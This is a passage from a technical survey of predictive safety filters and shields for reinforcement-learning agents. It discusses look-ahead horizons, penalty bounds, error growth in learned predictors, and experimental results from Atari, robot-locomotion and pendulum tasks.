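At the other extreme, systems that can stop or turn at once have no irrecoverable states, so $H^*$ is effectively zero and a horizon of one step is enough. Prakash and colleagues' grid worlds are like this, which is why vetoing single actions could work there.

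Most systems lie between these cases, and their $H^*$ is hard to determine. According to LaValle, there is no practical way to tell accurately whether a state leads inevitably to a collision. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* reports that most approximations either rule out too many safe states or give no proper guarantee. Its algorithm, which approximates the viability kernel, keeps the system safe indefinitely in two special cases with moving obstacles, but not in general.

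### Turning the horizon into a penalty

Thomas and colleagues use $H^*$ to calculate a penalty, not to set the length of a search. The penalty is large enough for an agent to learn to avoid irrecoverable states itself. In their modified version of the task, an agent that reaches an unsafe state stays there forever and receives a reward of $-C$ at every step.

To find the necessary $C$, they compare the best possible result of an unsafe action with the worst possible result of a safe one. In their proof, an unsafe action earns at most $r_{\max}$ for $H^*$ steps and $-C$ from then on. After a safe action, the agent can avoid violations forever, and it then earns at least $r_{\min}$ per step. Multiplying both totals by $1-\gamma$ shows that the safe action is worth more if

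$$r_{\max} - (r_{\max}+C)\,\gamma^{H^*} < r_{\min},$$

which rearranges to

$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}.$$

The penalty has to be larger when harm takes longer to arrive, because discounting reduces the weight of a distant punishment. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the formula gives:

| $H^*$ | $C$ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 1.7 |
| 500 | 151 |
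| 36,000 | about $10^{157}$ |

The first value looks small, but the agent receives that penalty at every step and also loses all future rewards. The last row roughly matches the delivery robot that had driven too far to get home on its battery, if it makes ten decisions per second. No learning algorithm could use a penalty of that size. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.9999 reduces it to about 36, but the agent then has to estimate rewards tens of thousands of steps ahead.

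The exponent in the proof appears to be off by one. It should be $H^*+1$ because an action that enters an irrecoverable state can be followed by $H^*$ more steps before the harm occurs, which is also why the filter needs one extra step. The correction makes little difference here, raising the necessary penalty from 0.106 to 0.117 at $H^*=10$.

This result still requires the agent to know the true value of every action, and therefore how the environment works. Thomas and colleagues next consider a predictor that returns a set of possible next states, $\hat{T}(s,a)$. They call it calibrated if the set always contains the state that actually follows. From these sets they define a pessimistic action value,

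$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = \tilde{r}(s,a) + \gamma \min_{s' \in \hat{T}(s,a)} \ \max_{a'} \ \underline{Q}(s',a'),$$

where $\tilde{r}$ is the reward including the penalty. At each step the agent chooses its best action, but the calculation assumes the worst outcome in the predicted set. Since the true outcome is always in the set, the pessimistic value can never be higher than the true one.

Thomas and colleagues prove that if any action available in a state has a pessimistic value of at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, then the action with the highest pessimistic value is safe. The penalty keeps the true value of every unsafe action below that threshold, and its pessimistic value is lower still. Any action whose pessimistic value reaches the threshold must therefore be safe. The theorem does not cover states in which no action reaches the threshold. The authors expect this to happen far from the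 training data, where the predictor can stay calibrated only by returning very large sets.

They also sketch a version for environments with randomness, where an action is irrecoverable if the risk of eventual harm is at least $p$ even under the best policy. They assume that such an action causes harm within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. The penalty formula then divides by $q\gamma^H - p$. As they note, $q$ cannot exceed $p$, so this quantity is negative, and for rewards between 0 and 1 no penalty satisfies the original inequality. More fundamentally, no penalty can reliably separate an action with a risk just below $p$, which counts as safe, from one with a risk of exactly $p$, which does not, because their consequences are almost the same.

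### What the experiments show about the horizon

Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization, the algorithm that Thomas and colleagues built on this theory, trains a policy and does not filter its actions at run time. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record what happens.
2. Retrain an ensemble, a group of models that all learn from the same data.
3. Start many simulated runs of $H$ steps from recorded states, using the current policy and the models, and update the penalty.
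4. Train the policy and its action values on a mixture of 10% real and 90% simulated data.

Thomas and colleagues considered using model predictive control at run time, but objected that it may be too slow for real-time robotics and that planning for reward over a short horizon can lead to poor performance. The algorithm they tested averages over the models' predictions, whereas their theorem uses the worst one, so the proof does not cover it. They made this change because using the worst case made the agent too cautious and seemed to hamper exploration.

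They trained four simulated robots to move forward: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", a four-legged ant and a humanoid. A violation meant falling over or, for the cheetah, touching the ground with its head. Averaged over five runs, the algorithm earned as much reward as four model-free safety methods or more, and had a fraction of their violations. The same algorithm without the penalty learned about as quickly but had more violations. When they fixed the penalty by hand, larger values led to fewer violations and slower learning.

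Thomas and colleagues tried both $H=5$ and $H=10$, found that 10 worked slightly better, and used it in all their experiments. They give no figures for the difference. This is weak evidence about how far a filter must look, because they did not measure $H^*$ for any of the robots and their agent could also learn about harm beyond the horizon through its learned action value. That value passes information back from later states to earlier ones, so a fall 20 steps away can discourage an action even when each simulated run lasts only 5 steps. A filter that only checks the next five steps, without a learned value, would miss that fall.

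### Searching every sequence in Atari games

Giacobbe and Kroening tested short horizons with a predictor that made no errors, because their shield runs Atari games forward in the same emulator the agent plays on. They wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games, such as not losing a life or not letting a gun overheat, and tested seven trained agents on each property from 30 starting states. Of the 301 combinations of agent and property, only 72 were free of violations. All seven agents violated 24 of the properties.

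A property is shallow if, whenever a violation occurs, a safe strategy was still available at most 10 frames earlier. This limits $H^*$ for that property. In the game *Assault*, for example, the gun overheats if the player fires too often in a short time. Holding fire on the last frame before overheating still prevents it, so looking one step ahead is enough. In *Double Dunk*, a basketball game, a player who steps out of bounds could have avoided it by turning back a few frames earlier.

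With a horizon of 3 steps, the shield fixed all the violated properties that Giacobbe and Kroening considered simple. Two of the agents satisfied every shallow property with a horizon of 5 and no further training. The shield also helped with some harder properties that the agents already satisfied in most runs. These results support the argument for a short look-ahead where its first premise holds, but the agents had violated only three shallow properties without the shield.

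Elsewhere the five-step shield often made no difference. With or without it, 26 of the 43 properties failed in every run for one agent, and 21 failed in every run for the other. Most likely, the agent could no longer prevent a violation by the time it came within five steps. Errors in prediction or search cannot explain these failures, because the predictor was exact and the search was exhaustive.

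The shield's formal guarantee allows this. Giacobbe and Kroening define a policy as bounded safe if it picks an action with a safe continuation of length $H$ whenever such an action exists. If none exists, any action satisfies the definition, and the shield lets the original policy continue. The toy car with a horizon of 3 is therefore bounded safe at every step, including the step where it crashes.

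### The cost of a longer search

The obvious remedy is to increase $H$, but with $n$ actions available at each step there are $n^H$ sequences to search, and an Atari game has 18 possible actions:

| Horizon | Number of sequences |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5,832 |
| 5 | about 1.9 million |
| 10 | about 3.6 trillion |

The shield seldom has to search every action sequence. It first tries the sequence that the agent's own policy would produce and explores others only if that one leads to a violation. It also stores unsafe sequences from one step to the next. When a safe continuation is easy to find, the search ends quickly. To reject an action, however, the shield must rule out every continuation, so the search takes longest when the agent is in danger and has little time to react.

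Knowledge of the system can reduce this computation. For the toy car, if full braking does not avoid a crash, nothing else will, so the filter can check each action by simulating full braking after it, without searching over other manoeuvres. But few systems have a single manoeuvre that is always the safest.

Sampling also avoids the exponential growth. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, Gonzalez Leon and Belardinelli) replaces the emulator with a learned model and the exhaustive search with a limited number of simulated runs. In each run, the agent follows its policy with some random noise added to its actions. Doubling the horizon then only doubles the computation. But these runs mostly cover what the agent is likely to do, and may miss an escape that the agent would never try under its policy.

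### Bowling and the meaning of "soon"

Giacobbe and Kroening give the game *Bowling* as an example of harm that arrives too late for a short look-ahead to catch. One of their properties forbids missing all the pins, but the throw that causes a miss happens hundreds of frames before it. An exhaustive search of even 200 frames is infeasible because it would cover about $10^{251}$ sequences of actions. The first premise of the argument for a short look-ahead, that harm follows soon after it becomes unavoidable, is therefore false for this game when steps are counted in frames.

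An Atari console shows about 60 frames per second, so a delay of 300 frames lasts only about five seconds. The search is impossible because the shield treats every frame as a new choice among 18 actions. If nothing the player does after the throw affects the ball, the search has to branch only up to the throw, and a single long simulation can then show where the ball goes. The horizon would still be hundreds of frames, but the number of action sequences would be manageable. If the player can still steer the ball, the search has to include those choices as well.

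A designer could instead define a badly aimed throw as unsafe at the moment of release. The violation would then come soon enough for a short horizon to catch it. But the designer would have to know in advance which throws miss, and avoiding that work was the reason for using a predictor.

Longer time steps also reduce the number of action sequences. The car that takes 2.5 seconds to stop needs 25 steps at ten decisions per second and only 5 at two per second. With three possible actions, the number of sequences falls from about 850 billion to 243. But at two decisions per second, a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 10 metres between decisions, so it has to start braking earlier.

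## What the learned predictor gets wrong, and how the filter allows for it

Giacobbe and Kroening's shield looked ahead with the game's own emulator, so its predictions were always right. No emulator reproduces a real robot or car exactly, so the filter needs a predictor learned from data. Some paths it predicts to be safe will end in a crash.

### Three kinds of predictor

A one-step dynamics model takes a state and an action and returns the next state. To look $H$ steps ahead, the filter applies the model $H$ times, feeding each predicted state back in. Each predicted state consists of ordinary quantities such as position and speed, so the filter can check it directly against the designer's rules.

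This is harder when the agent sees only images. An Atari screen consists of about 100,000 numbers (210 × 160 pixels with three colour values each), although the whole state of the game fits into 128 bytes of memory. A world model first compresses each image into a much shorter list of numbers, then predicts how that list changes with each action, without having to generate the images in between. He et al. built their filter on Dreamer, an agent that learns such a model. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) used its successor, DreamerV2.

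The compressed list has no entry labelled "distance to the wall", so both filters need another network to estimate from the list whether a state is unsafe. Even if the model predicts a future state correctly, this network may misclassify it. The network also needs examples of unsafe states, and He and colleagues accept that their agent must enter some during training. They compared several agents' predictions over ten steps by turning the compressed states back into images. An agent that had trained behind an exact shield, and so had never entered an unsafe square, predicted less accurately than theirs. They suggest that its model had trouble representing states that were missing from its training.

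The third kind of predictor is a classifier that estimates the chance of harm directly from a state, or from a state and an action. Bolla's safety critics work this way, as does the human-trained blocker. A classifier does not feed its output back in, so its errors cannot build up from step to step. But it has to learn the whole connection between an action and a later crash from examples, and when it is wrong, the designer has no predicted path to inspect.

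### How errors build up along a plan

We can work out how fast a one-step model's errors can grow. Let $T(s,a)$ be the true next state and $\hat{T}(s,a)$ the predicted one, and suppose they never differ by more than $\varepsilon$. Suppose also that if the predictor is given the same action in two slightly different states, the next states it predicts are at most $L$ times as far apart as the original two.

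Let $e_i$ be the distance between the predicted and the true state after $i$ steps. The filter starts from the measured state, so $e_0 = 0$ if the measurement is exact. At every later step the predictor starts from a state that is already wrong by $e_i$, which contributes up to $L e_i$, and then makes a new error of up to $\varepsilon$:

$$e_{i+1} \le L\,e_i + \varepsilon.$$

So $e_1 \le \varepsilon$, $e_2 \le \varepsilon(1+L)$, $e_3 \le \varepsilon(1+L+L^2)$, and after $H$ steps

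$$e_H \le \varepsilon\,(1+L+\dots+L^{H-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}.$$

If $L=1$, the sum is simply $H\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound comes to:

| Horizon | $L=0.9$ | $L=1$ | $L=1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 25 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 4.7 |

A ball rolling in a bowl comes to rest in the same place from slightly different starting points, so $L$ can be below 1, in which case the error levels off. But if a pole is balanced on its end, a small difference in its lean grows into a large one.

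Suppose $L=1.2$ and the filter can tolerate an error of 0.5 before it risks confusing safe and unsafe states. The bound then allows a horizon of 13 steps. Halving $\varepsilon$ extends the horizon to only 16 steps, and reaching 25 requires a predictor ten times as accurate. Better training adds few steps when the system amplifies errors.

A predictor with time steps twice as long is applied half as many times, but its $L$ is $1.2^2 = 1.44$. It improves the bound only if its error per step is below 0.022, the error that two old steps would have produced.

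This is a worst case, since errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but consistent errors accumulate. If the predictor assumes that the car travelling at 20 metres per second brakes at 8 metres per second squared, when it really brakes at 7.6, the predicted speed is off by only 0.04 metres per second after a tenth of a second. But the car needs 26.3 metres to stop, rather than the predicted 25.

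The filter accepts or rejects the current action based on a prediction that reaches all $H$ steps ahead, so replanning from the measured state at every step does not make that check more accurate.

### Why searching makes errors worse

The bound assumes that the prediction error is at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere along the plan. Designers usually estimate $\varepsilon$ from recorded data, but the planner's plans can include states far from those in the data.

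Suppose a filter samples 16 action sequences that would all end in a crash, and the predictor has a 5% chance of misclassifying each one as safe. If these mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one sequence passes is $1-0.95^{16}$, or 56%. With 200 sequences, it is almost certain. The one-path test allows an action if it finds one safe continuation, so a single mistake is enough to let the action through. Searching more sequences can reduce needless rejections, but with a learned predictor, it also gives the filter more chances to find a path that is safe only in the model. Mistakes about similar sequences tend to occur together, so the true probabilities would be lower, but they would still rise with the number of sequences.

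Numerical optimisation can make the model's errors a bigger problem than random sampling does. It keeps adjusting the actions in whichever direction improves the prediction, which can lead it to actions whose outcomes the model predicts wrongly. Researchers call this model exploitation. A filter that stays as close as possible to the agent's proposal has a related weakness. If the proposal fails the test, the closest action that passes usually belongs to a plan that only just satisfies the rules, so a small prediction error can make it unsafe.

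### Noise and ignorance

A drone's next position may be hard to predict because gusts push it about, or because the drone is tilted further than in any of the predictor's training data. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise such as the gusts, and epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. More data would remove only the epistemic uncertainty.

A filter can deal with noise by keeping a greater distance from unsafe states, because the strength of the gusts can be estimated from the data. Where the model has little training data, both its predictions and its noise estimate are unreliable, and so is any safety margin based on that estimate. It is safer to keep the plan out of those regions.

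A probabilistic ensemble can separate noise in the system from uncertainty due to limited data. Each network predicts a mean and a variance for the next state, and the variance estimates the noise. The networks start from different random weights, so their means tend to be similar where training data are plentiful and to differ elsewhere. The spread of the means therefore measures the uncertainty due to limited data, but imperfectly, because the networks are trained on the same data and can all make the same error.

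### A filter that plans only where its models agree

*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) presents UPSi, a filter built around this distinction. Like Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter, it searches for the smallest change to the agent's proposed action that allows a safe plan ending in a terminal set.

It first combines the predictions of $E$ networks, five in the experiments. Network $e$ predicts a mean $\mu_e$ and a noise covariance $\Sigma_e$. The combined noise estimate and the combined mean are

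$$\bar{\Sigma} = \left(\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} \Sigma_e^{-1}\right)^{-1}, \qquad \bar{\mu} = \bar{\Sigma}\,\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} \Sigma_e^{-1}\mu_e,$$

so networks that predict less noise carry more weight in the mean. The disagreement is

$$\hat{\Sigma} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} (\mu_e-\bar{\mu})(\mu_e-\bar{\mu})^\top.$$

The filter then calculates the noise as a share of the total uncertainty, $G = \bar{\Sigma}(\bar{\Sigma}+\hat{\Sigma})^{-1}$, and averages this share over the $n$ state variables. The certain set contains every combination of state and action for which

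$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\,G(s,a) \ge \xi.$$

With one state variable, a noise variance of 0.04 and a disagreement of 0.01 give a share of 0.8. That would pass the threshold $\xi = 0.7$ used in one task, but not the 0.9 used in the other two.

This measure has two weaknesses. It compares disagreement with noise, so the same disagreement can pass in a noisy system and fail in a quiet one. The average can also hide a problem with a single variable. If a drone has 12 state variables and the share is near 0 for one and near 1 for the other 11, the average is about 0.92, above the threshold of 0.9.

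Next, the filter calculates which states a plan could lead to. The plan's central path follows the combined mean, $z_{i+1} = \bar{\mu}(z_i,a_i)$. Around each point on it, an ellipsoid marks out where noise might take the system:

$$(s-z_i)^\top P_i^{-1}(s-z_i) \le 1.$$

The matrix $P_i$ sets the ellipsoid's size and shape. It starts at zero, because the filter knows the present state, and grows according to

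$$Q_{i+1} = (1+\beta^{-1})\,F_i P_i F_i^\top + (1+\beta)\,\epsilon\,\bar{\Sigma}_i,$$

$$P_{i+1} = (1+\tau^{-1})\,Q_{i+1} + (1+\tau)\,(e_i^{\max})^2 I.$$

In the top line, $F_i$ stretches and turns the old ellipsoid as the linearized system would, and $\epsilon\bar{\Sigma}_i$ adds the new noise. The second line allows for the linearization error, which is at most $e_i^{\max}$. The sum of two ellipsoids is not generally an ellipsoid, so the filter uses a slightly larger ellipsoid that contains the sum, with $\beta$ and $\tau$ chosen to keep it as small as possible.

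With one state variable, the ellipsoid is an interval, and both formulas together reduce to

$$p_{i+1} = |F_i|\,p_i + w_i + e_i^{\max},$$

where $p_i$ is half the width of the interval and $w_i$ is the largest possible noise. This has the same form as the error bound above, with $|F_i|$ in place of $L$. If $|F_i|$ is 1.2 and the last two terms add up to 0.01, the half-width is 0.26 after 10 steps. The plan can include a feedback controller that corrects deviations as they arise. If feedback reduces $|F_i|$ to 0.9, the half-width never exceeds 0.1. In practice $e_i^{\max}$ grows with the ellipsoid, so growth without feedback would be faster than these figures suggest.

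The disagreement $\hat{\Sigma}$ does not appear in the growth formulas. It affects the plan only through the last of these conditions:

- The central path must stay far enough from the unsafe states to keep the whole ellipsoid clear of them.
- The planned actions must leave room for the feedback corrections.
- The final ellipsoid must lie entirely inside the terminal set.
- Every state the plan might reach, with the action it would take there, must belong to the certain set.

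Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, the ellipsoids contain every state the system can reach. Within the certain set, the networks must never underestimate the noise, and their mean must be unbiased. The designer must also know how sharply the system's behaviour can change from one state to the next. To test the result, they simulated a cart balancing a pole 100,000 times, with a well-trained ensemble and known constants, and the ellipsoids consistently contained the simulated paths.

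### Tests against X-MPSC

The version that Frauenknecht and colleagues tested on learning agents is simpler. It has no feedback controller, does not allow for the error of the linear approximation, and checks only the central path against the certain set. If the optimiser cannot satisfy all the rules, it may break some of them at a heavy penalty. The researchers state that these simplifications invalidate the formal guarantees. They also tuned the size of the ellipsoids for each task, and for the drone they chose ellipsoids that cover only 40% of the predicted distribution.

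They compared this version with X-MPSC, a filter from 2024 that also plans with an ensemble but does nothing to keep plans out of regions where the networks disagree. There were three simulated tasks, each with eight random seeds:

- In Pendulum, the agent swings a pendulum upright while avoiding a range of angles on one side. UPSi looks 10 steps ahead.
- In Cartpole, it moves a cart one metre to the right without letting the pole lean more than 24 degrees. UPSi looks 15 steps ahead.
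- In Drone, it climbs half a metre without tilting more than 10 degrees in either direction. UPSi looks 9 steps ahead.

Agents with UPSi broke the rules less often during training than agents with X-MPSC, and did about as well at the tasks. The difference was larger in Cartpole and Drone. Frauenknecht and colleagues think this is likely because model exploitation is a bigger problem when there are more state variables. They report violations only as curves, but give figures for how the filters behaved. In this table, the ranges run from the lowest seed to the highest:

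| | Pendulum | Cartpole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps with no acceptable plan, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| Steps with no acceptable plan, X-MPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| Actions changed, UPSi | 11–52% | 46–96% | 81–100% |
| Actions changed, X-MPSC | 0–50% | 0–80% | 0–39% |
| Seconds per decision, UPSi | 0.04–0.10 | 0.27–1.7 | 10–26 |
| Seconds per decision, X-MPSC | 0.25–0.96 | 0.41–9.1 | 4.7–37 |

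UPSi found a plan more often even though its plans had to satisfy an extra condition. It also changed far more actions, although many of these changes may have been tiny. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement comes from the certain set, because the filters also calculate their safety margins differently and use different solvers.

UPSi is also far too slow for a real drone. It needs at least 10 seconds per decision, but a drone has to correct its tilt many times a second. The researchers name the slow optimisation and the simplifications as main limitations.

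### Counting crashes in a world model

The filters in Goodall and Belardinelli and in He et al. count how many simulated runs of the agent's policy contain an unsafe state, rather than calculating the set of reachable states. Random gusts or sticking controls vary from run to run, so the count reflects this noise without using ellipsoids.

Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent samples is likely to stray from its true value, gives the number of runs needed. Let $X_j$ be 1 if run $j$ stays safe and 0 if it does not. The average of $m$ runs then differs from the true probability by $\epsilon$ or more with a probability of at most $2e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives the formula in Goodall and Belardinelli's test. For an error of 0.05 with 95% confidence,

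$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 0.05^2} = \frac{3.689}{0.005} \approx 738.$$

Halving the error from 0.1 to 0.05 requires four times as many runs. Run length does not appear in the formula, because each run, however long, counts as one safe or unsafe result.

He and colleagues used far fewer runs. They simulated 20 runs of 2 steps in a grid world and 10 runs of 6 steps in a world where a car drives towards a cliff. Their filter intervened if more than 15% of the runs were unsafe. With 10 runs, an action passes if at most one run is unsafe, so an action with a 30% chance of harm in the model would pass about 15% of the time.

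Even so, the filter prevented most violations. For comparison, the researchers tested the same kind of agent with no filter and with a version of Giacobbe and Kroening's shield, which uses the real simulator. The table gives the average number of violations per episode after training:

| World | No filter | Learned world model | Exact simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, always the same | 2.25 | 0.30 | 0 |
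| Grid, new layout each episode | 33.7 | 4.50 | 0 |
| Cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

In the grids, the exact shield prevented every violation and the learned one did not, though the two also searched differently, which affects the comparison. In the world where the controls often stick, the learned filter did about as well as the exact shield. The filter helped less while the model was still learning. In the changing grid, it reduced violations during training by only 8%, from 15,309 to 14,018.

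Goodall and Belardinelli ran 512 simulations per decision, enough to estimate the probability of a violation to within about 6 percentage points with 95% confidence. They tolerated a 10% risk of a violation and allowed for an estimation error of 9 percentage points, so the agent could continue only if at least 99% of the simulations were safe. If six or more were unsafe, the backup policy took over.

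The world model predicts a cost for each state instead of labelling it safe or unsafe, and the filter adds up the costs along each simulated run. If the model cannot predict which of two frames a laser will hit the player in, it can assign half the cost to each, and the run will still count as unsafe. Each run lasts 15 steps, a length that DreamerV2 uses to limit compounding errors, and a learned estimate extends the check to 30 steps, or two seconds of play.

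In *Assault*, where the player must avoid lasers and keep the gun from overheating, the filter reduced violations during training from 11,726 to 8,579. In *Seaquest*, which involves a submarine with limited oxygen, it reduced them from 15,697 to 4,889. Both results come from single training runs, and Goodall and Belardinelli call them preliminary.

Hoeffding's inequality covers only the error from using a limited number of runs. Goodall and Belardinelli prove their result for simulations of the true environment. With a learned model, more runs bring the estimate closer to the model's probability of harm, which may differ from the real one. If the model overestimates how well the car brakes, all 738 simulated cars may stop in time even when the real car would not, and a million more runs would not correct the error.

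To cover the model's error as well, the designer would need a limit on how much the model's predictions can differ from reality. Suppose the predicted probability of any outcome at each step is within 0.01 of the true one. Over 15 steps, the estimated chance of harm could then be wrong by up to $15 \times 0.01 = 0.15$, however many simulations the filter runs. That is more than the 10% risk the designer was willing to tolerate. Goodall and Belardinelli leave finding such a limit for their learned model to future work. He et al. say their filter lacks the formal guarantees of earlier shields because its safety depends on how well the model matches the environment.

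### A linear model with a margin for error

Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding*, went the other way and simplified the predictor. Their filter, RAMPS, uses a linear model,

$$z_{i+1} = A z_i + B a_i + c + w_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the model's error, assumed to be at most $\varepsilon$ in each coordinate. In one version, $z$ is the state itself and ordinary regression finds $A$, $B$ and $c$. In the other, a neural network first turns the state into a longer list of features that change in an approximately linear way. Researchers call this a Koopman model. In both versions, $\varepsilon$ comes from the errors on data held back from training.

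The designer describes the safe region by flat boundaries of the form $p^\top z + b \le 0$. An error made $k$ steps before the end of a prediction reaches the end multiplied by $A^k$. After $j$ steps, the accumulated errors can therefore move the system towards a boundary by at most

$$E_j(p) = \varepsilon \sum_{k=0}^{j-1} \lVert p^\top A^k \rVert_1,$$

and the plan has to keep at least this far away from it. With a single state variable and $A = L$, this is exactly the bound derived above. With several variables, it can be much tighter, because it counts only the errors that push the system towards the boundary in question.

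One example is a cart whose state is its position and speed, with a limit on position and time steps of a tenth of a second. An error in predicted speed shifts the predicted position by a tenth as much on each following step. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the margin is 0.06 after 5 steps and 0.55 after 25. The general bound with $L=1.2$ gave 4.7 after 25 steps.

The filter also limits how fast the system may approach the boundary. The full condition at step $j$ is

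$$p^\top \hat{z}_j + b \le \lambda^j\,(p^\top z_0 + b) - E_j(p).$$

If $\lambda = 0.9$, for example, the distance left after one step must be at least 90% of the current distance plus the margin. These conditions are all linear in the planned actions, so finding the plan closest to the agent's proposal is a quadratic program. Solving it takes between 0.23 and 0.40 milliseconds on average, depending on the task.

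RAMPS chooses its horizon at every step. The shortest allowed horizon depends on how quickly an action can affect the variable that has a limit. A motor changes a pendulum's speed at once but its angle only one step later, so a filter that limits the angle must look at least two steps ahead. The filter looks for the longest horizon, up to five steps, for which an acceptable plan exists.

A shorter horizon needs a smaller margin, so the filter may find an acceptable plan at a shorter horizon when it can't at a longer one. But the longer plan can also fail because harm has become unavoidable, and switching to a shorter horizon then only hides the problem. For example, at speed 4 with 5 free cells ahead, the toy car can safely move 3 cells and then 2, but it crashes on the third step. If the filter finds no acceptable plan at any horizon, a backup policy takes over. In the walking and running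 tasks, the backup policy took over in fewer than 2% of steps.

Ambadkar and colleagues tested the filter on a pendulum and four simulated robots, the largest of which has 348 state variables. They compared it with SPICE, an earlier filter that also uses a learned model, and with three algorithms that train the agent under a limit on cost. CUP and P3O limit the average cost, while Sauté is designed to keep the cost within its limit with probability one. PPO and SAC are two standard algorithms for training the agent behind the filter. The table gives the average number of violations during training:

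| Method | Pendulum | Hopper | Cheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauté (cost limit with probability one) | 91 | 703 | 183 | 1,221 | 319 |
| CUP (average cost) | 184 | 673 | 122 | 1,883 | 172 |
| P3O (average cost) | 173 | 620 | 185 | 1,481 | 183 |
| SPICE, Koopman model | 87 | 459 | 169 | failed | failed |
| RAMPS, regression, PPO | 69 | 193 | 7 | 162 | 137 |
| RAMPS, Koopman model, PPO | 53 | 172 | 26 | 111 | 154 |
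| RAMPS, Koopman model, SAC | 25 | 49 | 21 | 242 | 11 |

RAMPS usually had far fewer violations than the other methods. On Humanoid with PPO, however, its results overlapped with those of CUP and P3O, and the regression version's violation count varied between runs by almost as much as its average. Switching from PPO to SAC on Humanoid reduced violations from 154 to 11.

The simple regression model was about as safe as the more accurate Koopman model, and safer on Cheetah. Its larger errors led to a wider margin, which reduced the agent's reward somewhat. Accuracy alone helped less. SPICE also used a Koopman model, but had 459 violations on Hopper, compared with 172 for RAMPS with PPO. When Ambadkar and colleagues removed the margin from their filter, violations continued throughout training, whatever other settings they tried.

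The margin is only as good as $\varepsilon$. Ambadkar and colleagues choose a high percentile of the recorded errors and prove that a new error exceeds it with a probability of at most

$$\delta = 1-q+\frac{1}{(2N)^{1/3}}+\frac{1}{4\cdot 2^{1/3}N^{2/3}},$$

where $q$ is the percentile as a fraction and $N$ is the number of recorded errors. If the filter finds a plan at every step, the agent then stays safe for $K$ steps with a probability of at least $1-K\delta$. With the 99th percentile and 10,000 recorded errors, $\delta$ is about 0.047, and the guaranteed probability reaches zero after 22 steps. With unlimited data it would reach zero after 100. The experiments went much better than this guarantee requires, so it explains little of the filter's success.

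The proof also assumes that new errors come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. This is doubtful for an agent that is still learning, because it keeps reaching new kinds of states. RAMPS uses the same $\varepsilon$ everywhere, so its margin does not widen when the agent moves beyond its data. UPSi would not plan there, but its optimisation takes seconds, while RAMPS takes less than a millisecond.

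## What stands in for the future beyond the horizon

A plan of $H$ steps leaves out everything that happens afterwards, however accurate the predictor is. With $H=3$, the toy car's filter accepted a plan that left the car moving too fast and too close to the wall to stop. The predictive safety filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger rules out such plans by requiring every plan to end in the terminal set, where a known controller can keep the system safe. For a car among fixed obstacles, this set could contain all the states in which the car is stopped, and the controller could simply keep the brakes on.

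### Proving that a safe plan will always exist

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, outline a proof that such a filter never runs out of plans. The terminal set must contain no unsafe states, and the terminal controller, $\kappa$, must always keep the system inside it. The proof then goes as follows:

1. At time $t$, the filter has a valid plan $a_0^*,\dots,a_{H-1}^*$, which leads through the states $s_1^*,\dots,s_H^*$ and ends in the terminal set.
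2. The system executes $a_0^*$. If the predictor is exact, it arrives in $s_1^*$.
3. Drop $a_0^*$ from the plan. The remaining $H-1$ actions lead from $s_1^*$ to $s_H^*$, through states that the filter has already checked.
4. Append the action that the terminal controller would take in $s_H^*$. It leads to another state in the terminal set.

The result is a plan of full length that starts from the actual state and satisfies every condition:

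$$a_1^*,\ a_2^*,\ \dots,\ a_{H-1}^*,\ \kappa(s_H^*).$$

Suppose the toy car, at speed 3 with 9 free cells, has a plan to move 3, 2, 1 and 0 cells. After the first move, it can still move 2, 1, 0 and 0. The filter can switch to a different plan if the agent's next proposal allows one, and the same argument then applies to that plan. Having a plan at one step therefore guarantees having one at the next, a property control engineers call recursive feasibility.

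With a terminal set, the case for a short look-ahead no longer has to assume that harm follows soon or that the search always succeeds. The proof holds however long harm takes to occur, so the filter no longer needs a horizon longer than $H^*$. If a search fails, the filter can follow the plan it stored earlier. However, the designer has to supply the terminal set, and the filter has to start from a state in which it can find a first plan.

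The proof still assumes that the system arrives exactly where the filter predicted. If the toy car had only 6 free cells and slid one cell too far on its first move, the rest of the plan would take it into the wall.

To allow for such errors, Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2018 filter makes the limits stricter towards the end of the plan. A limit of 1 becomes $1-\epsilon_i$ at step $i$, where

$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon\,\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho^{\,i}}}{1-\sqrt{\rho}}.$$

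The parameter $\epsilon$ sets the size of the margin, and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly feedback brings the system back to its plan after a disturbance. When the filter reuses the old plan, every planned state moves one step earlier, where the limit is looser, which leaves room to correct the latest error.

One test of the filter used a simulated pendulum that had to swing from hanging down, at 0 degrees, to upright, at 180 degrees, without passing 185. The terminal set contained states within 30 degrees of hanging down, with speeds of up to 30 degrees per second, where the controller could safely do nothing. Every plan had to bring the pendulum back into this set within 20 steps. After eight episodes, the agent with the filter had swung the pendulum upright without breaking any limits, whereas the learning policy without the filter broke them.

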